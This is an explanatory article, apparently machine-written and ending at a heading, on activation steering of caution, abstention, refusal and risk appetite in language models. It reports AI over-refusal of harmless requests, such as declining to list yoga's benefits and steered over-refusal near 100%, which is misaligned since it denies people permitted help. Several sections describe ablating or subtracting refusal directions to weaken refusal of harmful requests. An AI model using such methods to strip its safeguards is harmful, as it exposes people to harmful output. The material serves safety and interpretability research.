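# Activation steering of risk appetite and caution in language models

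## What activation steering is and which kinds of caution it can change

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by editing the numbers it computes while it runs, without changing its weights, the fixed values that training produced. A company might use one model in two products and want it to be willing to guess and support unlikely ideas in a brainstorming tool, but careful in a tool that answers customers' questions about their medicines. Retraining a copy for each product is slow and costly, and steering lets the company adjust a number instead. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) described their own version similarly, saying that users who are "extremely cautious about untruthful replies" should increase the steering strength, while users who also need helpful answers should keep it lower.

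*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies that found the effects of steering fragile and highly sensitive to the chosen strength, and adds that one fixed strength often works poorly across varied inputs. Anyone who wants to rely on steering has to know what the strength setting multiplies and which kind of caution it changes, because the word "caution" covers several behaviours that need not occur together.

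### Activations and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of one, and repeatedly predicts the next token. Every token starts out as a list of numbers, its embedding, which a stack of layers then adjusts. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) steers Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with 36 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation. Each activation is therefore also a point in a space of 2,560 dimensions, and researchers speak of directions in that space.

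A layer adds to the list and leaves the earlier content in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one token at a time. With *x* for the activation that enters the layer, the arithmetic is:

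*y* = *x* + Attention(*x* and the activations of earlier tokens)

next *x* = *y* + MLP(*y*)

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, and every later layer can read it. The same is true of a steering vector added at a middle layer. The remaining layers process the altered activation as they would any other, so the change affects the prediction of the next token. This is why researchers usually steer in the residual stream.

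### The two basic edits

An edit needs a direction to push along. The commonest way to get one, and the one from which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) starts, is the difference in means. The builder collects prompts on which the model behaves cautiously and prompts on which it behaves boldly, records the activation at one chosen layer for each, averages the two sets separately and subtracts:

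*v* = (mean activation on the cautious prompts) − (mean activation on the bold prompts)

The result *v* is a steering vector. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual prompts and keeps the difference between the two sets. If the sets also differ in topic or length, some of that difference stays in the vector too.

The first edit is addition. It replaces the activation *h* with

*h′* = *h* + *a*·*v*

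where *a* is the steering strength. A positive *a* pushes towards caution, a negative *a* towards boldness, and zero leaves the model alone.

The second edit, directional ablation, removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. It uses *u*, the steering vector shrunk or stretched to length one:

*h′* = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*

Here *h*·*u* is the projection of *h* on *u*. It is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and it measures how far *h* extends along the direction. Ablation has no strength setting to choose.

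A three-dimensional example shows how both work. Suppose the activations average (3, 1, 2) on the cautious prompts and (1, 1, 0) on the bold ones. The difference is (2, 0, 2), which has a length of about 2.83, so the unit vector *u* is about (0.71, 0, 0.71). Now suppose the model computes *h* = (2, 1, 0) partway through a new prompt.

| Activation | Value | Projection on *u* |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious mean | (3, 1, 2) | 3.54 |
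| Bold mean | (1, 1, 0) | 0.71 |
| *h*, unedited | (2, 1, 0) | 1.41 |
| *h* plus two units of *u* | (3.41, 1, 1.41) | 3.41 |
| *h* minus two units of *u* | (0.59, 1, −1.41) | −0.59 |
| *h* after ablation | (1, 1, −1) | 0 |

The middle entry never changes, because the two averages agree there. Adding two units brings the activation almost level with the cautious mean. Subtracting two units overshoots the bold mean. The bold prompts average 0.71 along this direction, but the edited activation is at −0.59, which may lie outside the natural range (the values that occur on ordinary inputs without steering). Ablation also overshoots, but by less, because it sets the projection to zero, which in this example is bolder than the average bold prompt.

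Addition also shifts an activation by the same amount wherever it starts. Adding two units to an activation already at the cautious mean would move it from 3.54 to 5.54, well beyond any activation the builder averaged. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this as a major limitation of plain addition, because the same strength can produce different behaviour depending on how much of the behaviour the context has already elicited.

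Strengths also can't be compared directly across set-ups. If the builder adds the raw difference (2, 0, 2) instead of the unit vector, a strength of 1 moves the activation by 2.83 units. Even with unit vectors, published strengths vary widely. Itai and colleagues report most of their results at a strength of 16, while Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, went up to 900 on Google's Gemma 2. Activation sizes differ considerably between models and layers, so Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, set the strength as a multiple of the typical activation length at the layer they steered. They settled on 0.65 for a Llama and a Qwen model and 0.05 for a Gemma model, so this scale doesn't provide a universal setting either.

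In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) added a vector at one layer but ablated a direction at every layer, applying both edits to every token. If they had ablated the direction at only one layer, a later layer could have written the missing component back into the residual stream.

### Early history, 2023 to 2024

Activation steering took its present shape in little more than a year. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work, including a 2020 system that used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations and 2022 research that ran a new optimisation to find each steering vector. In June 2023 Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the sub-units that carry information between tokens, and raised the truthfulness of an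 early chat model called Alpaca from 32.5% to 65.1% on a benchmark of common misconceptions. That August Turner and colleagues introduced activation addition, which needs no optimisation. It runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations on a new prompt. In October *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) set out a wider programme that paired reading a concept from the activations with controlling it, and listed both addition and projection among its operations. A vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy, so in December *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged the differences over many pairs of multiple-choice prompts, identical except for the answer letter at the end. It steered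 seven behaviours, including refusal. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues applied the difference-in-means method to refusal in 13 open chat models.

### Four behaviours that go by the name of caution

**Risk appetite** is how readily a model picks a gamble over a safer option of similar expected value (the average payoff over many plays). For example, Zhu and colleagues offered their model a choice between $5 for certain and a 5% chance of $100. Both are worth $5 on average, but a model with a large risk appetite takes the gamble. Economists express this more precisely with the certainty equivalent, the sure sum that the chooser would accept in place of the gamble. A risk-averse chooser would settle for less than the gamble is worth on average, a risk-neutral one would want exactly that amount, and a risk-seeking one would hold out for more.

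**Confidence** is how sure the answer sounds. Asked when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened, a model can reply "1932, without a doubt" or "1932, I think, perhaps 60% sure". This verbal confidence can differ from the probability the model gives its answer when it computes the next token.

**Abstention** is withholding an answer. If someone asks when the film *Casino Royale* came out, the careful response is to ask which one, because more than one film has that name. If someone asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel that Itai and colleagues use as an example, the careful response is "I don't know." *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), sorts the grounds for abstaining into three groups: the question itself, the limits of the model's knowledge, and human values such as safety.

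**Refusal** is abstention to avoid harm, as when a model declines to write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock. A common failure is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request. When Arditi and colleagues added their refusal direction to a Gemma model, it declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Lim and colleagues instead use "abstention" only for cases where the model cannot answer reliably, and treat refusal separately.

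A model can score high on one kind of caution and low on another. Without any steering, Qwen3-4B refused all the harmful requests in Itai and colleagues' test set, yet it answered some of the ambiguous questions and some of the questions about invented things. When asked about an unspecified bill on the Pledge of Allegiance, it gave a wrong date without expressing doubt. A model's confidence also doesn't always determine whether it abstains. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models under scoring rules that stated the minimum probability of being right at which answering was worthwhile. Two of the models appeared able to apply a stated probability when tested on that alone, but their abstention rate hardly changed with the threshold.

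The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Lim and colleagues asked a model who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony, and steered its answer in two ways. With the abstention vector added, Llama 3.1 replied that there is no record of any such person. With the refusal vector added at the same layer and strength, it replied, "I can't provide information on that." Among all valid replies, between 87% and 96% of those under the abstention vector cited missing information or false premises, depending on the model, and at least 96% of those under the refusal vector cited safety. The correct answer to the example question is Cleopatra, so the model under the abstention vector denied a fact rather than just withholding an answer, which shows that a higher rate of abstention doesn't prove a model is more honest.

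The four kinds of caution can't necessarily be adjusted independently. Cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two directions agree, is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Lim and colleagues found values from 0.25 to 0.68 between abstention and refusal in three models, and reducing abstention also weakened the refusal of harmful requests. Itai and colleagues, using different prompts and a smaller model, found less overlap, with values from 0.09 to 0.19 between the directions for ambiguity, missing knowledge and harm. Neither comparison includes risk appetite.

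### How to measure each kind

For risk appetite the measure is simple: the probability with which the model picks the gamble, with and without steering. Abstention needs at least two numbers. Sort the replies to a set of questions into *c* correct, *w* wrong and *a* abstentions. Then

coverage = (*c* + *w*) / (*c* + *w* + *a*)

accuracy among answered questions = *c* / (*c* + *w*)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and the figures show why one number is not enough. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

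| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Coverage | 48% | 99% |
| Accuracy among answered | 46% | 24% |

o4-mini has slightly higher overall accuracy, but it also gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A model can raise its accuracy on the questions it answers just by skipping all but the easiest, so *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at matched coverage, where each answers the same share of the questions. If a steering vector lifts this accuracy from 24% to 46% while halving coverage, the operator may have learned only that the model can abstain. Finding out whether it abstains on the right questions requires a comparison with another method that skips the same number.

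Two rates measure the two kinds of refusal error. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, whether the request is direct or disguised to get past the model's training. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, compute both for their steered models. Neither rate means much without the other, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless.

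All these rates depend on who or what sorts the replies. Arditi and colleagues count a refusal whenever a reply contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and have a second model judge whether the content is harmful, since phrase-matching cannot detect harm. Many replies mix an objection with an attempted answer. Under the abstention vector, Lim and colleagues' Qwen model did this in 60% of cases and withheld an answer completely in another 28%. The choice of sorting rule can matter more than the effect being studied. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, two ways of coding the same model's replies gave abstention rates of 20% and 1%. Refusals can also fall without an equal rise in harmful replies. When Lim and colleagues steered that Qwen model away from abstention, it stopped declining 72% of harmful requests, but only 36% of its replies were harmful.

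## Building a steering direction for caution

To build a steering direction, a researcher chooses the behaviour to steer, the prompts to contrast, the token at which to record activations, the layer and tokens to edit, and the steering strength. The order matters because the prompts determine the vector, and testing different layers and strengths only shows how best to use it. Itai and colleagues followed this whole procedure for three causes of abstention (an ambiguous question, missing knowledge and harm), mainly on Qwen3-4B.

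### Choosing the behaviour

The contrast can capture what a prompt calls for or what the model does in response, and the two can differ. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) gave models impossible maths and coding questions, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction separated impossible questions from answerable ones before the model began its answer, with an average score of 0.939, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models often answered the impossible questions anyway. Du and Hu then built a second direction from the models' behaviour, contrasting impossible questions where the model pointed out the problem with ones where it gave an answer. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40.

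Contrasting prompts may therefore produce a vector for recognising a problem instead of one for acting on it. The recognition vector can still be useful. In the clearest cases, steering with it changed replies more often than steering with a random direction did, by 33 to 52 percentage points.

The alternative is to keep only prompts that produce the intended behaviour. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of four prompts: one beyond the model's knowledge, one harmful, and an answerable partner for each. They kept a set only if all six of their models declined the first two prompts and answered the partners, which left 213 of 269 sets. This filter gives a clean contrast in behaviour but excludes the cases an operator most wants to fix, where the model should decline but answers.

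Itai and colleagues built a steering vector by contrasting prompts that call for abstention with prompts that are answerable. They evaluated it using the abstention rate, which is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains, and the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. A useful vector raises the abstention rate without raising the over-abstention rate much.

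### Writing the contrasting prompts

Besides length, *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists other unwanted differences between prompt sets that can end up in the vector, including syntax, shared wording, answer format and task framing. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful requests from collections of attacks and their harmless ones from a general instruction set, which includes tasks such as rewriting a sentence in the negative. The two sets differ in much more than harm, and Itai and colleagues call this kind of contrast "source-independent".

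They propose "slot-flipped" pairs instead, which share a template and differ only in the phrase that should trigger abstention. One of their pairs for missing knowledge is:

- **Template:** Who wrote the novel {ENTITY}?
- **Calls for abstention:** Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?
- **Answerable:** Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?

The template's contribution to the activations appears in both averages, so it cancels in the subtraction. The remaining difference comes from the titles, and over many pairs the main thing the titles on one side share is that they are invented. For ambiguity, the change can be as small as dropping "2006" from a question about the 2006 film *Casino Royale*. The harm pairs are less closely matched. One pairs picking a front-door lock with drafting a weekly meal plan, so the topic changes along with the harm.

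Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, wrote the pairs. In each original question, it replaced one phrase with a phrase of the same type from a dataset of the opposite kind. Rule-based filters and a second pass by Kimi K3 then removed faulty pairs, leaving 1,199 of 1,200 for ambiguity, 767 of 1,000 for missing knowledge and 377 of 500 for harm. Since the same model wrote and checked the pairs, it could have missed its own mistakes.

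Itai and colleagues computed each direction from 64 pairs. The slot-flipped directions changed abstention more than the source-independent ones for all three causes, whether added or subtracted, and had a noticeable effect even at small strengths. This is probably because all the vectors have length one, so any part that encodes topic or style leaves less for abstention. For example, if a source-independent vector has a cosine of 0.5 with a clean abstention direction, adding 16 units of it moves the activation only 8 units along the clean direction, and the rest of the movement changes something else.

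The comparison favours the slot-flipped directions, because all the test questions were slot-flipped too. Itai and colleagues didn't test either kind of direction on questions written in another way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) offers some evidence that wording matters less than this result suggests. Braun built vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat with seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. However, both sides of each contrast always shared the same question, so he didn't test the mismatched sets that slot-flipping is meant to replace.

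The prompts should also describe situations where the behaviour could occur, without naming it, as *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) recommends. Prompts that discuss refusal could produce a vector for the topic of refusal rather than the act of refusing.

Braun compared vectors built from small samples with a vector built from 500 pairs. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. By that standard 64 pairs is on the low side, although closely matched pairs may need fewer. Braun also found that a vector tends to steer weakly and push more prompts the wrong way if the differences for individual pairs point in many directions instead of roughly agreeing with their average. This agreement takes little compute to check, so a lack of it is a useful warning sign.

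### Recording and subtracting the activations

Itai and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the prompt. At that position, the attention layers can draw on information from the whole question, and the model is about to generate the first word of its reply. Arditi and colleagues tried every token that the chat format places after the user's request, and the last one gave the best refusal direction in 9 of 13 models.

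Another option is to average activations over the text the model writes. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports better steering from activations averaged over the reply than from those at the end of the prompt. Averaging probably suits a trait that shows throughout a reply, such as a hesitant tone, better than a decision the model makes in its first few words.

After subtracting the averages, Itai and colleagues scaled each vector to length one. The raw differences were about 100 units long in Qwen3-4B and about 10 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Qwen3-4B, from the middle layers onwards, they were longer for harm than for the other two causes. Without scaling, the harm vector would have shifted the activations most at the same strength setting.

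Researchers who can't match the prompts closely can instead remove unwanted variation from the activations. Du and Hu found the 100 directions along which activations on answerable questions varied most, removed them from all activations, and then took the difference in means. This raised the score for detecting impossible questions from 0.907 to 0.939.

### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Itai and colleagues added each vector at each layer in turn. In the early layers, a push of 16 units often broke the text, with more than 10% of replies collapsing, for example into repeated tokens. The vectors affected abstention mostly in the middle layers. Of the model's 36 layers, the most effective was layer 20 for ambiguity, 19 for missing knowledge and 17 for harm.

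One explanation is that the middle layers separate the two kinds of prompt best. Itai and colleagues measured this with the Fisher discriminant ratio, which compares the gap between the two sets' averages with the spread within each set. The ratio peaked at layer 21 for harm (2.65) and layer 23 for missing knowledge (1.15), close to the layers where steering worked. But it didn't rise notably for ambiguity, which they could also steer, so separation can't be the whole explanation.

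Activation size may also matter, because activations usually grow as layers add to the residual stream, so the same 16 units would disturb early layers more. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers prose between calm and stormy registers, controls for this by scaling the strength to each layer's activations, as Lim and colleagues did. Steering still worked best in the middle layers of its 28-layer model, so activation size doesn't seem to fully explain their advantage.

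Arditi and colleagues excluded the last fifth of the layers because a direction there may represent particular output words. Removing such a direction could prevent the model from starting a reply with the "I" of "I cannot" without stopping it from refusing.

"Middle" is also only a rough guide. For refusal, Arditi and colleagues selected layers ranging from 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B to 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) warn in *TopoSteer* that a poor choice can be worse than not steering at all. The search therefore has to start afresh for each model.

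Arditi and colleagues used a selection rule that others can copy. They computed a candidate vector for every layer and token position and tested each on 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. They then chose the vector whose ablation reduced refusal most, provided that

- adding it made refusal likely on harmless prompts,
- ablating it barely changed the model's predictions on harmless prompts (a KL divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, below 0.1), and
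- it came from the first 80% of the layers.

They estimated refusal from the probability of typical opening words instead of generating full replies, and the search took about an hour even for the largest models. Itai and colleagues generated and judged full replies, using about 1,310 GPU hours in total. The shortcut suits refusals because they tend to begin with stock phrases, but a request for clarification can start in many ways. Itai and colleagues also chose their most effective layers using the test results, so the effects at those layers are best cases. Choosing the layer on one set of questions and measuring the effect on another would avoid this bias.

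Researchers agree less on which tokens to edit. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts activation addition, which edits one token position, with the method of Panickssery and colleagues, which edits every position as the model writes. Editing one position disturbs less of the computation, but the effect may fade over a long reply.

### Sweeping the strength

Itai and colleagues tried strengths of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in both directions. The effect grew with strength, and 16 gave the largest change with few collapsed replies. At 32, more than 10% of replies collapsed in some settings. They used strengths from 0.25 to 8 for Llama 3.2 3B, whose raw differences were much shorter.

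Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why such a sweep has a usable middle. In a simplified model, they proved that the probability of the steered concept follows an S-shaped curve as the strength rises. Damage follows a different curve. For small strengths, the error in predicting ordinary text (the cross-entropy) grows with the square of the strength *a*:

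increase in error ≈ ½ · *V* · *a*²

Here *V* measures how unevenly the vector favours some likely next words over others. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage.

At very large steering strengths, the prompt has almost no effect on the prediction. A language model rescales its activations to a standard size before it predicts a word, so when *a*·*v* is far larger than the original activation, the rescaled activation depends almost entirely on the steering vector. Tests on 11 language models mostly matched these results, but the tests used concepts such as joy and evil rather than abstention.

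Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the text degenerates, then searching below it for the strongest effect that keeps the loss of quality within a set limit. Coherence can fall abruptly as strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B at once, and all 313 replies were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. Gibberish contains no harmful instructions or wrong answers, so a steered model can appear safer just because its output is incoherent.

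A steered model can write coherent text while abstaining from everything, so coherence isn't enough either. In Itai and colleagues' sweep, adding the vectors caused excessive abstention at moderate strengths and above. Qwen3-4B already refused every harmful request, so steering couldn't improve its refusals, but it still increased over-abstention on the paired harmless requests.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) give exact rates for strong steering in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They built 11 directions from different kinds of refusal and tested them on 200 prompts, half of which should be refused. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of each group.

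| Direction built from | Gemma 2 9B: refusal | Gemma 2 9B: over-refusal | Llama 3 8B: refusal | Llama 3 8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Incomplete requests | 92% | 94% | 65% | 70% |
| Indeterminate requests | 96% | 93% | 97% | 93% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 98% | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| Harmful requests | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

In each row the two rates rise almost together, so overall accuracy stays near 50%. With the "indeterminate" direction, Gemma refused at least 43 of the 50 harmless prompts it had previously answered. Joad and colleagues say they choose the smallest strength that reaches 90% refusal while keeping over-refusal under a cap. Judging by the table, a strict cap would often rule out every strength that reaches 90% refusal.

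A sweep also needs a control, because any large push might disrupt a model enough to change how often it abstains. Itai and colleagues repeated their sweep with random vectors of the same length, nearly perpendicular to the abstention directions, and found no systematic change in either rate. They ran this control only once, but it suggests that the push's direction matters, not just its size. It doesn't show that the unsteered model relies on the abstention directions, or that the edited activations stay within their natural range.

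The study tested two small models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on short English questions built from templates. Real requests are often longer, and the reason to abstain may not be in a single phrase. The judge model recorded only whether a reply abstained, so the results don't show how many of the remaining answers were correct.

### Steering for one cause of abstention moves the others

Itai and colleagues tested each direction on all three kinds of question. Steering with the ambiguity direction also changed how often the model abstained on questions about invented things, but not how often it refused harmful requests. The missing-knowledge and harm directions each affected abstention on both of the other kinds of question. For example, an operator might subtract the harm direction to reduce over-refusal. When Itai and colleagues subtracted it and asked who played a made-up character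 in the film *When We First Met*, the model named an actress who doesn't exist. Before steering, it had expressed uncertainty.

The directions that worked best had cosines of 0.163 between ambiguity and missing knowledge, 0.190 between missing knowledge and harm, and 0.092 between ambiguity and harm. Even a cosine of 0.190 means that a push of 16 units along one direction moves the activation about 3 units along the other. That is within the range of strengths Itai and colleagues tested, where even small settings had noticeable effects. This figure is approximate because the best directions came from different layers. Cosines are also symmetric, so they can't explain why some cross-effects were one-sided. Later layers presumably respond differently to each push.

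An operator who wants to change only one cause could subtract the shared part from the vector, which brings the cosine at that layer to zero. This may not be enough, because *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* shows that directions at right angles can still affect each other when someone intervenes on them.

Estimates of the overlap also vary widely. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan found almost no overlap between refusal and abstention for lack of knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B.

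| Study | Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | Missing knowledge and harm, at the layer of greatest overlap | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| Lim and colleagues | Abstention and refusal | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Itai and colleagues | Missing knowledge and harm, most effective directions | 0.19 |
| Du and Hu | Impossible questions and harm, average over models and tasks | 0.09 |
| Aaliyan | Missing knowledge and harm, average over layers | 0.05 |

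Part of the spread comes from where each team measured, since a peak will exceed an average. The choice of prompts probably matters too. Son and colleagues kept only prompts that the models actually declined, so both of their directions include the act of declining. Itai and colleagues included prompts that the model sometimes answered, as did Du and Hu, so these two teams' directions may reflect recognition of the problem more than the response to it. Shared topic and format can also inflate the cosine. Du and Hu's average was 0.24 before they removed the main variation among answerable questions.

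Removing a direction may be more selective than adding one. When Aaliyan ablated the refusal direction, refusal fell from 98% to 16%, while abstention for lack of knowledge went from 82% to 88%, a change within the margin of error. When Joad and colleagues ablated their safety direction, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported and similar requests, but adding any of their 11 directions raised refusal of every kind. Itai and colleagues subtracted a fixed 16 units, which can push an activation well past the point where ablation stops. This may be why subtracting their harm direction also changed other behavior, while ablating Aaliyan's refusal direction didn't.

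Operators have no proven way to get more "I don't know" replies without also getting more refusals. Son and colleagues found that the parts specific to each kind of refusal separate sharply only in the final layers, and they expect that selective control will have to target the mechanisms there. Arditi and colleagues avoided those layers, where a vector may change the words of a refusal but not the decision behind it. Until selective control is possible, an operator who steers for one cause of abstention has to measure the effect on all of them, including the refusal of harmful requests.

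## Steering risk appetite in choices under uncertainty

A gamble usually has no right answer, unlike a question about who wrote an invented novel, where the right answer is "I don't know". Sensible people can choose differently, so a model that gambles more under steering hasn't necessarily become better or worse. Tests of risk appetite therefore measure how far steering shifts the model's choices and whether they shift together across different kinds of risk.

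### Measuring risk appetite

Suppose someone can have $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000. The gamble's expected value is

0.8 × $4,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $3,200

The gamble pays $200 more on average, yet most people take the sure $3,000. Their certainty equivalent (the sure sum they would accept instead of the gamble) is therefore at most $3,000, which is below the expected value, so they are risk-averse in this choice.

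In the loss version, the choice is between losing $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of losing $4,000. The gamble's expected value is −$3,200, which is $200 worse than the sure loss. Most people gamble anyway, hoping to lose nothing. Their certainty equivalent for the gamble is at least −$3,000, which is above its expected value, so the same people are now risk-seeking.

With small probabilities both preferences reverse:

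| | The choice | Expected value of the gamble | What people typically do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely gain | 80% chance of $4,000, or $3,000 for sure | $3,200 | Take the sure gain |
| Likely loss | 80% chance of losing $4,000, or a sure loss of $3,000 | −$3,200 | Gamble |
| Unlikely gain | 5% chance of $100, or $5 for sure | $5 | Gamble |
| Unlikely loss | 5% chance of losing $100, or a sure loss of $5 | −$5 | Accept the sure loss |

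Psychologists call this the fourfold pattern. It fits people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and it means that people's risk appetite depends on the choice they face. Zhu and colleagues used these four choices as their test and wanted a steering vector that would raise or lower gambling on all of them.

### Building a vector from 3,000 choices

Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They mapped which gambles the model preferred, then looked for a direction in its activations that tracked this preference, instead of writing cautious and bold prompts.

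Every gamble in the mapping stage had the same three possible payoffs, $0, $50 and $100, and only their probabilities varied. The model made 3,000 choices, each between two gambles. After each choice, a new random gamble replaced the rejected one. The model had no access to its earlier choices. Shuffling the order of the two gambles prevented a tendency to answer "A" from favouring any particular gamble.

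The sequence is a Markov chain, meaning that each step depends only on the current state, which here is the gamble the model last kept. To read a preference map from it, Zhu and colleagues assume that the model swaps its current gamble *z* for a new gamble *z′* with probability

*A*(*z′*, *z*) = π(*z′*) / (π(*z*) + π(*z′*))

where π measures how strongly the model favours a gamble. If π is 1 for the current gamble and 3 for the new one, the model switches 75% of the time. Offered the reverse swap, it would switch back 25% of the time. Since 1 × 0.75 equals 3 × 0.25, moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends three times as long at the better-liked gamble. The number of times the model keeps each gamble, after some smoothing, is therefore an estimate of π.

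To link this map to the activations, Zhu and colleagues showed the model each gamble on its own, asked for one word on how appealing it was, and recorded the activations. They then used Lasso regression to predict π from these activations. Lasso chooses a weight for each entry of the activation to minimise the prediction error plus a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty pushes the weights of uninformative entries to zero. The remaining weights, scaled to length one, form the steering vector.

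One weakness of this method is that the map records the model's preference for each gamble, which depends on expected value as well as risk. For example, a 90% chance of $100 appeals to both cautious and bold choosers. The vector may therefore partly represent how attractive a gamble is. Adding it would still make the model gamble more, but it might also make the model overvalue bad gambles, which is different from tolerating risk at fair odds.

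Zhu and colleagues compared the vector with two others. To build the first, they had the model state the most it would pay for each gamble, and ran the same regression on these certainty equivalents. To build the second, they took the difference in means between 20 words such as "danger" and "gamble" and 19 words such as "safety" and "prudence".

### Results on choices, ratings and text

Zhu and colleagues scored each vector by its steerability:

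steerability = ¼ × Σ [*p*₊(*zᵢ*) − *p*₋(*zᵢ*)]

The sum runs over the four test gambles. For each one, *p*₊ is the probability that the model takes the risky option at a strength of +900, and *p*₋ is the same probability at −900. If steering moved every choice from 30% to 70%, the score would be 0.4. The average can hide an uneven effect, since a vector that completely controlled two of the choices and had no effect on the other two would score 0.5.

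The vector derived from risk and safety words barely changed the model's choices. Both behaviour-based vectors made the model gamble more when added and less when subtracted. All three vectors had length one, so steering strength can't explain the difference.

These are best-case results, because Zhu and colleagues picked the best layer using the same four gambles. The best layers were 39 and 41 in a 42-layer model, both in the last fifth of layers, which Arditi and colleagues avoided for fear of steering particular output words. The sample prompt lists the gamble as option A. If the gamble always came first, a vector that favoured the letter A would appear to increase risk appetite. Repeating the test with the options swapped would test for this.

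The result on choices also didn't carry over to a smaller model. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct took the risky option 100% of the time on all four gambles, and none of the vectors changed this noticeably. Zhu and colleagues call this a ceiling effect, which explains why steering couldn't increase gambling but not why a strength of −900 didn't reduce it.

The second test used 150 real-world risks, including bungee jumping, betting on horses and plagiarism. The model rated each from 1 (not risky) to 7 (extremely risky). The Markov chain vector shifted the ratings most in both directions, though it only narrowly beat the certainty-equivalent vector under positive steering. This is encouraging because the gambles used to produce the vector didn't involve sport or plagiarism. The word vector did better on these ratings than on choices, and it beat the certainty-equivalent vector under negative steering.

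In the third test, the model completed sentences such as "I think stealing an additional TV cable connection off the one you pay for". Subtracting the Markov chain vector led the model to call this "not ethical", while adding it led the model to call it "a slightly more minor offense" than other thefts. The same vector had the opposite effect on cheating on an exam, which the model called "wrong" when steered towards caution and, more harshly, "a very bad idea" when steered towards risk. The evidence on text is weaker than the evidence on choices and ratings because it consists of word clouds and selected examples.

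The best layer depended heavily on the task:

| Vector built from | Best layer for choices | Best layer for ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain of choices | 39 | 8 |
| Certainty equivalents | 39 | 28 |
| Risk and safety words | 41 | 2 |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model perceives a risk earlier in its processing than it decides about it, as psychologists find in people. Another possible reason is that early layers have small activations, so a strength of 900 is a much larger push relative to them. Either way, an operator can't rely on one control at layer 39 to change both how the model judges risks and how it chooses. Changing both would probably take two vectors, each with its own strength.

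The vectors at different layers aren't interchangeable either. The Markov chain and certainty-equivalent methods are supposed to capture the same preference. Their vectors had a correlation of 0.64 at layer 41, but only 0.04 at layer 10 and −0.63 at layer 1, where they pointed largely in opposite directions.

### Bold descriptions and bold choices

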